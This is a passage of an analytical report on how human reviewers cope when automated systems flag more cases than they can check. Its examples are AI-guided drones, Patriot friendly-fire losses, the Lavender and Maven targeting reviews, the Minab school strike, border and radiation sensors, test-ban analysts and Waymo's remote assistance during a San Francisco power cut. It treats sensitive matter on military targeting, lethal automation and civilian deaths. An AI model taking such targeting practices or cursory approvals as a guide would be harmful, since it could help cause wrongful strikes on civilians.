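There are also signs of AI targeting at the front. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that a small Russian drone was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 when it hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target. Ukraine is a party to the war, so its conclusion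 needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, Russia lets AI control the final minutes of flight, which Ukrainian cargo pilots handle themselves.

### One operator and three strike drones

The American military has tested a version in which a person still chooses each target. Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* describes a test announced by the software company Auterion at Camp Blanding in Florida in January 2026. One operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three targets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* adds that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the attacks, while the drones navigated and carried out the strikes.

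Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes what may be the same event or a very similar one, with a leader drone and three attack drones. In the military's video, a narrator said that the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both accounts can be true if the drone found the objects and the operator selected them. The difference matters because an operator who only starts the mission, without marking the targets, has not judged them.

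The test showed that one person can send three drones at three targets. Auterion's chief executive concluded that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete", but the operator had only three targets to judge, and the organisers had presumably placed them on the range. With 30 targets, some might have moved before the operator got to them.

### Orders in ordinary language

The Pentagon wants software that lets one person command many kinds of vehicle by voice or text. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million in prizes for such a system. In the announcement, the general who leads the military's autonomous warfare group said the human, as the ethical decision maker, must always understand what the system is doing and why.

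An order in ordinary language can contain a difficult judgement. In one of the sample orders quoted by Breaking Defense, the vehicles must hold their position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The operator gives this order once, however many vehicles there are, but someone or something must then decide whether each approaching object is a threat. If the software refers doubtful objects to the operator, the workload again grows with the number of objects. If the software decides by itself, the operator has in effect approved an area bounded by the line.

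The guidance for companies also requires the software to work when the connection comes and goes. It must show operators realistically whether they can reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". A similar problem had already occurred at Fort Campbell, where one commander recalled giving orders while the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date. An operator who sees an old position may approve an action without knowing that the situation has changed.

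On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. It said that one operator can direct a mixed fleet but did not say how many vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The department plans to publish the results when the challenge ends.

### Who reports the ratios

| Case | What the operator decides | What the operator no longer has to do | Vehicles per operator | Who supplied the figure |
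|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm at Fort Campbell | Plan and group orders | Steer vehicles and usually choose them | Over 100, some simulated | The developers, with workload data |
| Ukrainian cargo drones | Destination area and final minutes | Fly the route | Not given | – |
| Lasar's Group | Conduct of a whole raid | Fly each bomber separately | 5 | News report about the unit |
| Auterion's strike test | Each target | Fly to the target | 3 | The manufacturer |
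| Swedish strike test | Area and start of the mission | Choose the target | 1 | News reports of a test by the makers |
| Pentagon's command software | Orders in ordinary language | Program each vehicle | Not given | – |

The highest ratio of drones to operators has the best data, but the data come from people who both built the system and commanded the swarm. Auterion sells the software it demonstrated, and a company has little reason to publicise trials in which its operator fell behind. The five bombers of Lasar's Group are closer to ordinary use, though a unit that is short of pilots may accept losses that planners elsewhere would not.

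A buyer could learn more from a manufacturer's demonstration by asking how many doubtful objects appeared per hour, how long the operator spent on each and what share of the decisions were wrong. Adding decoys and civilian vehicles to the range would let the buyer measure these directly. A trial with three drones and 30 ambiguous vehicles would demand more judgement from the operator than a flight of 100 drones towards targets that someone had already identified.

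## Records of air-defence and targeting crews under load

When weapons hit the wrong targets, investigators sometimes reconstruct what the operators saw and how long they had to decide. Two of the best-documented cases are the losses of a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 to Patriot missiles in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and can fire interceptors automatically. In the same war, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the F-16. Nobody was hurt, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

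Each crew supervised one battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted up to 62 batteries and nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days. Including the two aircraft, there were 11 engagements, or about one per battery every five and a half months. Firing decisions were too rare for their number to explain the errors.

### One minute to judge a symbol

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its radar display. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the symbol represented an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. This is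 longer than the 15 seconds that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give for a veto, but the two figures may cover different parts of the process.

The crew's one quick check was to send a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. The British board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have prevented the Tornado from answering on that code as well.

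This check added little because the software already used a missing IFF reply, along with the flight path and other features, to recognise hostile missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

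Other units might have supplied independent information, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board judged that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crew followed the rules of engagement, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would have found nothing wrong with its review.

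### An order to get ready

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how they arranged it. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready again.

About a week later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.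 The interceptor searched for the missile, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The extra check failed because a single step both prepared a launcher and released its missile. Similar confusion could arise in any system where the operator has to remember what will happen in the current mode if they give a routine command or don't respond.

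An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted. He thought hindsight had made the board confident that the evidence had been sufficient, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Shortage of time, false tracks, training and trust

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one in 20,000. But Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of its 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* puts the share at 25% because it includes the F-16 incident. High overall reliability was therefore a poor reason to trust any single warning, as with the fleet's flags for rare cases.

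The Defense Science Board blamed three shortcomings. The encrypted IFF system worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Mostly automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

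Hawley puts more weight on training and trust. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews. Training emphasised fixed drills, and the Army encouraged crews to trust the system without question. The head of Army air defence described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* adds that the general worried that crews were not taking in what their displays showed.

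These causes would need different remedies. An extra minute would do little for a crew that has learned never to question the computer. Better training would have made the crew in the Tornado case more sceptical, but they would still have lacked the communications to check their suspicion. In the F/A-18 case, a separate command for preparing the launchers might have prevented the shot, even with the same crew and the same false track.

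An earlier accident also shows that more time may not be enough. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, like an attacker. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings and work it out in their heads or on paper. An engineer had argued in the 1970s for adding a rate-of-change indicator.

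Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, the crew asked about the airliner and got an answer about the Navy aircraft. Someone reviewing referrals from several drones could make the same mistake if the software renumbers objects during a review.

After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also fired at nothing else. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles, which Patriot was there to stop, often arrive too fast for such approval, and that luckily no more came. The new rule was therefore never tested against them.

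The Army also began teaching crews how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Approvals said to take 20 seconds

Targeting staff face a different kind of load because they may have to check long lists of targets. The best-known account of very short reviews is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, and approving dozens a day.

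The officers said staff had checked a sample of several hundred targets and found that about 10% were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking whether the target was a man would have missed most of these errors.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This contradicts the testimony about what the software did, but not necessarily about the 20 seconds, because analysts could be required to examine each target independently and still spend little time on it.

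Readers of this testimony can't check which units the officers served in or whether others worked the same way. People troubled by what they did may be more willing to talk to a journalist. The officer was estimating from memory, and colleagues may have examined the same targets before or afterwards.

If the estimate is right, the officer's own caseload doesn't explain why the checks were so short. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. The officer may have had other duties, or commanders may have wanted targets quickly. The officer may also have seen no point in looking longer, as in the laboratory experiments where people approved a machine's output without examining it.

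### Cases per officer per shift

The table shows how many cases one officer can review in an eight-hour shift, first without pauses and then at 70% utilisation. The last column gives the number of shifts needed to review 1,000 cases at 70% utilisation.

| Time per case | Cases per shift without a pause | Cases per shift at 70% | Shifts for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 1,008 | 1 |
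| 1 minute | 480 | 336 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 67 | 15 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 11 | 89 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 3 | 357 |

At 20 seconds per case, one officer could clear a list of 1,000 targets in a day. At two hours per case, the same list would need more than 350 officers, and twice as many if two people had to check each target independently. Outsiders can work out the longest possible average review from just the number of approved targets and the size of the staff. Without the staff figure, they can't tell whether the targets were reviewed carefully.

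### Target lists in the Iran war

The United States used AI-supported targeting on a large scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Palantir's Maven Smart System helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports 5,500 targets for US forces by 11 March. From these figures, the rate after the first day appears to have been about 400 targets a day.

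Reviewing 400 targets for half an hour each would take about 36 officers per day at 70% utilisation. A large military could provide that many, so the pace alone did not make careful review impossible. Much of the checking could also have been done before the war. The Washington Post reports that the two militaries spent thousands of hours building target lists beforehand, and that the United States had planned for such a conflict for decades. The United States brought in more analysts to vet targets during the war, but the newspaper doesn't say how many.

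A US official said in a broadcast carried by WHYY that cuts had reduced the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian deaths by 90% and the equivalent staff at the military's Middle East command by two-thirds.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported higher figures. The building had once belonged to a naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

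Analysts had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* likewise names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. Even someone who carefully reviewed the target in the main database would not have seen the note.

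The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report of a different warning that the database did contain. Three anonymous sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets had repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored these alerts for the sake of "expediency". Harici, also summarising CNN, adds that a target based on such intelligence could enter the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

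If these accounts are right, the software flagged the case and a person with authority approved it without the check that the flag called for. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A human may have made the final decision on the school as well. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

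It also seems to have been unclear who was responsible for checking the intelligence. According to ifeng, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Just as operators who share a queue can each leave a case to the other, staff may have left this check to software that was not designed to do it.

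It is much less clear how far time pressure or AI caused the error. One person told the Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the analysts, and three said that older targets might not have been vetted again. But the site had changed about ten years earlier, so analysts could have checked it long before the war. A former senior official also expected that the building had been on a target list before anyone used Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that the language model Claude, which worked with Maven, did not directly create targets.

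The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by releasing the investigators' findings. The investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, in which an official blamed the delay on failures that went back years. The Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting after more than 120 days, and the Pentagon had still not released the findings by late November. Until it does, the details come mostly from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to another office or to the software.

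### More strikes and more deaths in Somalia

Long-term figures could show whether AI support affects targeting accuracy, but other changes usually happen at the same time. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for claims that Maven had reduced harm or improved accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the article's figures, which come from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

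In the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived in Somalia in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the following two years, it recorded 153 such strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. Recorded deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

Maven may have made more strikes possible by finding more targets. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the standard of certainty for strikes there. That change could explain both the additional strikes and the higher death rate. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it.

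### The reviews that leave no trace

Investigators study wrong strikes, but the targets that analysts correctly reject rarely become public. Suppose that one cell receives 100 wrong targets and rejects 90, while another receives ten and rejects none. Both cells then strike ten wrong targets, and their public records look the same even though analysts in the first caught most of the errors. Similarly, nobody has published a list of the occasions when a Patriot crew looked at a false track and held fire.

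Some errors leave little record. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises a case in which Maven detected a vehicle during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and a ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two people, and a farm worker lost his right arm. The military rejected the worker's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

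Inquiries can also focus on the wrong causes. *Machine Failing* points out that military operators usually staff these boards and want to avoid implicating the officials who bought the system. The Navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. Counting the causes named in such reports would probably overestimate operator error and underestimate poor displays.

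Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. A targeting cell could log how long each review took, what the reviewer opened and how many targets were rejected. A second team could then examine a random sample of the approvals. If 1% of approved targets were wrong, a sample of 300 would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the true error rate was below 1%. The second team would need intelligence that the first reviewers lacked, because without it the team would have approved the school too.

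## Records of large sensor networks with human reviewers

Operators do not have to steer ground sensors or radar stations, so they spend almost all their time checking flags. Some of these sensor networks have run for decades, and their records show what happened when there were more flags than operators could check.

### One ticket for every alert

In 2005, the US Border Patrol had more than 11,000 seismic and magnetic sensors in the ground along the borders with Mexico and Canada. When a sensor detected movement, a computer opened a ticket and a dispatcher radioed an agent, who went to look and reported the cause. *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2005) examined five days of tickets from three southwestern and three northern sectors.

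| | Southwestern sectors | Northern sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor alerts in five days | 29,710 | 2,077 |
| Average time between alerts in one sector | 44 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Alerts whose cause nobody established | 62% | 7% |
| Apprehensions | 252 | 5 |

At least 90% of the alerts with a known cause were false. Trains, local traffic and animals set off most of them. In the southwest, about 8% came from people crossing illegally, and agents caught roughly a quarter of those.

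The other tickets stayed unexplained because the dispatcher couldn't pass on the alert in time, no agent was free or the agent arrived too late. Each southwestern sector received 14 times as many alerts as a northern sector but explained almost six times as many, about 750 a day.

If 8% of the unexplained alerts were also real, about 1,500 real alerts went unresolved in the three southwestern sectors in five days. The number of groups that got through would be smaller, since one group can set off several sensors. The share of unexplained alerts that were real may also have been below 8% if agents went to the most promising alerts first.

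Dispatchers were part of the bottleneck. Between September 2001 and March 2005, the Border Patrol gained 1,255 agents and lost three of its 244 dispatchers. At one site, a single dispatcher handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras. If relaying an alert takes 30 seconds, alerts arriving every 44 seconds would take up 68% of one dispatcher's time. Dispatchers also had to keep the radio free during emergencies such as a risky vehicle stop. At that rate of alerts, ten minutes of radio silence would delay about 14 of them.

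The sectors could have made the sensors less sensitive, which would have meant fewer false alerts but more misses. But no sector official reported analysing how accurate the alerts were, so they had no basis for choosing a setting. Whether an alert got a response depended largely on who was free. Ignoring alerts when staff are busy can drop strong signals as well as weak ones, whereas a higher threshold would have dropped the weakest first.

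### Fewer alarms at ports, more objects on radar

US Customs and Border Protection has about 1,300 monitors that measure radiation from vehicles and cargo entering the country. *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* reports that the monitors' plastic detectors sense radiation but can't distinguish a threat from harmless natural material. After an alarm, an officer has to inspect the cargo again.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed settings that ignore low-level radiation more selectively. Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016) reports that alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings, which spared officers more than 230,000 alarms. Where officers had been busy almost all the time, waits would have fallen by a larger share than alarms did, as in the earlier queueing calculations.

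Raising a threshold normally means missing more real threats. PNNL's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) reports that the new settings also detect threats better. This is possible if the new test is better at telling harmless cargo from dangerous cargo, not just less sensitive. But PNNL was assessing its own design, and real smuggling attempts are probably too rare to confirm the result in use.

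Further reductions were harder to achieve. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described a plan to upgrade the monitors at busy ports and cut nuisance alarms by 99%. Customs officials later told GAO that replacement monitors had produced more nuisance alarms than planned in tests.

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, uses filters that remove slow objects from its radar data. In PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects and decision to shoot them down*, the retired Canadian general Scott Clancy explained that radar data can overwhelm operators, so they filter out whatever doesn't fit the threats they expect. A drifting balloon doesn't look like a bomber or a cruise missile. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the continent in early 2023, it emerged that NORAD had failed to detect four earlier balloons in real time (Erickson, 2023,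 *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, transcript with summary). The filters may not have been the only reason for those failures.

NORAD then lowered its limits for speed and for the strength of the radar reflection. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Lieutenant General Pelletier of NORAD accepted that this could bring more false contacts, such as birds or windblown dust, and thought the change had probably revealed the objects detected afterwards. In *Remarks on the United States Response to Unidentified Aerial Objects*, Biden (2023) counted three, over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. According to DefenseScoop, NORAD's commander told reporters that the adjusted filters also categorized radar tracks better.

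When a radar filter like this wrongly removes an object, the miss goes unseen because the object never reaches an operator. An unanswered border alert, by contrast, leaves a ticket that an auditor can count.

### Merging signals from many stations

The network that monitors for nuclear tests has far more detailed public records, and people still review every event on its final automatic list. CTBTO (2012), the annual report of the test-ban treaty organisation, gives a planned total of 337 facilities: 80 stations that sample the air for radioactivity, 16 laboratories, and 241 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea or infrasound (sound in the air too low for people to hear).

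This network's software groups signals from different stations into one event if they could have come from the same place at the same moment, whereas the border system opens a case for each signal. Analysts keep an event if it was recorded by at least three seismic stations, two infrasound stations, two underwater stations or a suitable combination. Events must pass a stricter test to be included in the final bulletin.

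Requiring several stations to detect a signal removes many false signals, but this works less well as the network grows. Suppose each station has a 1% chance of a false signal in any ten-second window. With ten stations, at least three have false signals in the same window about once a day. With 50 stations, this happens about 120 times a day. If each of the 50 stations has a 5% chance instead, it happens in almost half of all windows. The software therefore also has to check whether the arrival times fit a single location.

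The results come out in stages:

- After one hour, the first automatic list uses the main seismic stations and the underwater stations.
- After four hours, the second adds infrasound and further seismic stations.
- After six hours, the third includes data that arrived late.
- Within ten days, analysts aim to publish a reviewed bulletin. The plan is to cut this to about two days once the treaty enters into force.

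Producing the lists in stages leaves time for slow signals to arrive. Infrasound travels at roughly 300 metres per second, so it takes almost three hours to reach a station 3,000 kilometres away. Governments that need a quick answer can use an early list, while analysts start with the most complete one.

Where sensors stood in a line, experienced border agents could informally combine the alerts, using their order to estimate a group's direction, speed and size. But the computer still opened a ticket for each sensor. If a typical crossing set off five sensors, opening one ticket per crossing would have lengthened the interval between tickets from 44 seconds to more than three and a half minutes.

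### What the analysts reject and add

Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, count 1.27 million events on the final automatic lists from June 1999 to May 2023, or about 145 a day. Analysts kept or added 945,000 events, of which 760,000 met the criteria for the final bulletin.

Graham and Le Bras report in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* that analysts rejected about 43% of the automatic events. About 20% of the events in the final bulletin were ones the software had missed. Analysts also corrected the arrival times of 47% of the signals in the bulletin, so reviewing involves much more than accepting or rejecting events.

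Analysts in Vienna review the software's flags and also search the recordings, partly with other software, because the flags alone would not reveal the events the software missed. *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts added about 36 events a day between 2010 and 2022. Most were small, but one was a magnitude 4.4 event in South America that eight seismic stations had detected. The software put this event on its first list but dropped it from the second and third because adding data made the automatic result worse. An analyst then restored it.

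All six nuclear tests that North Korea announced appear in the final bulletin, the smallest at magnitude 4.1. Graham and Le Bras estimate that the bulletin is complete down to about magnitude 3.9, so a smaller secret test could escape notice. Covering smaller events would be expensive. The number of events N above magnitude m follows

log₁₀ N = A − 1.33 m

where A is a constant. Going from magnitude 3.9 to 3.4 would therefore mean about 4.6 times as many events.

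After the human review, software looks for events with a natural or other non-nuclear cause. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report that it rules out 32% of the events. It tests another 14% but cannot rule them out, and the rest are too small or have too little data to test. Governments make the final assessment.

### When one earthquake fills the queue

Even in this network, at least 20% of the work exceeds the unit's capacity, and the unit often needs two outside helpers to publish on time. Qorbani and colleagues report that the number of analysts has grown only slightly while the number of events has risen significantly.

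The earthquake off Japan on 11 March 2011 put the process under much greater strain. In *Recovery of the largest aftershock sequences using waveform cross correlation*, Kitov and Saragiotis count 743 events in the final bulletin for that day, about as many as the network normally publishes in eight and a half days. A ten-day deadline leaves some room for such a surge that a one-hour deadline would not.

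The software also became less accurate during the aftershocks, when analysts most needed it. Because so many signals arrived at once, it combined signals from different aftershocks into events that had never happened, and analysts rejected thousands of proposed events. It also missed real aftershocks, probably because of a rule against accepting two similar signals at one station within 90 seconds. The rule stops the software from counting echoes of one earthquake as new earthquakes, but in this sequence the second signal often came from another aftershock. Analysts built 23% of the events in the sequence from scratch.

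A drone fleet that merges flags would face the same problem. If its software treats every truck seen at a crossroads within 90 seconds as the same truck, it will record a convoy as one case, but a window that is too short will split one truck into several cases.

Kitov and Saragiotis tested software that compares new signals with recordings of earlier earthquakes in the area. It found between 74% and 93% of the reviewed events on each day of the sequence. It performed worst at the start, when help would have been most useful, and improved once it could use aftershocks that analysts had already reviewed.

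### Whether thresholds rise under load

The public records of these four networks don't document operators gradually raising the threshold as false referrals accumulate, though one might expect them to.

| Network | Sensors | Flags per day | False flags | Reviewers | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US border, 2005 | Over 11,000 | About 6,000 in three southwestern sectors | At least 90% of explained alerts | 241 dispatchers, plus agents | Most southwestern alerts never explained |
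| US ports | About 1,300 | Not given | Not given | Customs officers | New settings cut alarms by 44% to 78% |
| NORAD radar | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Lower limits after a missed threat |
| Test-ban network | 241 stations, excluding air sampling | About 145 merged events | 43% rejected | Analysts and outside helpers | More help and new software |

The ports openly changed their settings once and measured the effect on alarms. NORAD lowered its limits after a failure that everyone could see. These cases suggest that organisations correct the error that has recently caused them the most trouble, which was false alarms at the ports and a missed detection at NORAD.

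The test-ban organisation has kept its criteria in writing and detects smaller events than it did 20 years ago. It also controls what enters the review queue, and began routine analysis of infrasound in 2010, when the rate of false events was low enough for people to review the results. In 2025 its member states' experts approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA as the new starting point for the analysts' review, according to CTBTO (2026). The program is meant to improve the initial list of events rather than shorten it.

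Thresholds could still often drift without anyone noticing. A technician who lowers the sensitivity of a noisy sensor may leave no record, and the border sectors kept no accuracy figures that would have revealed the effect. The border records do show that the share of flags anyone checks can fall sharply while the threshold stays the same.

### The same networks with seconds to decide

The test-ban network's method would fail if answers were due within seconds, because most of the signals would still be on their way. The fastest earthquake waves take about 13 minutes to reach a station a quarter of the way around the globe. Drones watching the same road could merge their reports much sooner, but a person would still need time to judge each merged case.

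Border agents couldn't reach a sensor in seconds either. A dispatcher with a camera might see what had set it off that quickly, but in 2005 the dispatcher had to turn the camera manually, and cameras covered only about 5% of the border. The Border Patrol had tested cameras that turned automatically, but they didn't always point at the right sensor, and the system couldn't handle several sensors near one camera going off in quick succession.

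NORAD's filters run automatically, so they could meet such a deadline. The people who then judge the object have hours if it is a slow balloon, but they might have no more than a minute if it is a fast missile, which is how long the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado.

Ports could keep human review because officers can hold a truck until they have checked it. The deadline for a review then depends on how long a queue of vehicles the port will tolerate. A drone can't stop the truck it is watching, but it can often follow it. Software could decide within seconds whether to follow a truck, and a person could correct that decision a few minutes later, as the analysts in Vienna correct the automatic lists. This would not work for a strike, because nobody can reverse one.

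## Robotaxi fleets and the San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. When a taxi's software has low confidence in what to do next, staff in an office can help, a service the industry calls remote assistance. Like a truck at a port, the taxi can usually stand still while a person reviews the problem. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers, who advise a driver but don't drive.

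Waymo's fleet is the best documented. Its agents watch a car only after it requests help, so Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Software assigns each request from a shared pool to a free agent with the right training. The agent might check whether the car is empty, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control throughout and can reject the advice.

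Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that answers to its cars' questions take seconds on average. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

### 43 cars per agent

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or roughly 43 cars per agent. This ratio doesn't show how many cars an agent can handle, mainly because Waymo does not disclose how often its cars request help. Some of the cars are also charging, parked or under repair at any moment, and the 70 agents include a senior team that deals with collisions and the police.

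The published figures are consistent with very different workloads. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents would be busy about 71% of the time at one request every four miles, but only about 3% of the time at one request every 100 miles.

The ratio may also be out of date. Waymo operated in six cities in February, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports 13 operating areas by November.

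### The afternoon of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request for an agent to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution during early deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller power cuts.

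Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, a timeline of the day:

- From noon, some signals were dark, but the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, and answers took longer.
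- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Under the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had causes other than the power cut, such as ordinary congestion.

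Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Most crossings went well, but the requests for confirmation formed a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

### How a cautious check overloaded the agents

The referrals had a shared cause, so they arrived in a burst, like the grouped cases in the earlier queueing calculations. The check added a little work for each dark signal, which agents would hardly have noticed with a few cars and a local power cut. But Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city by December 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

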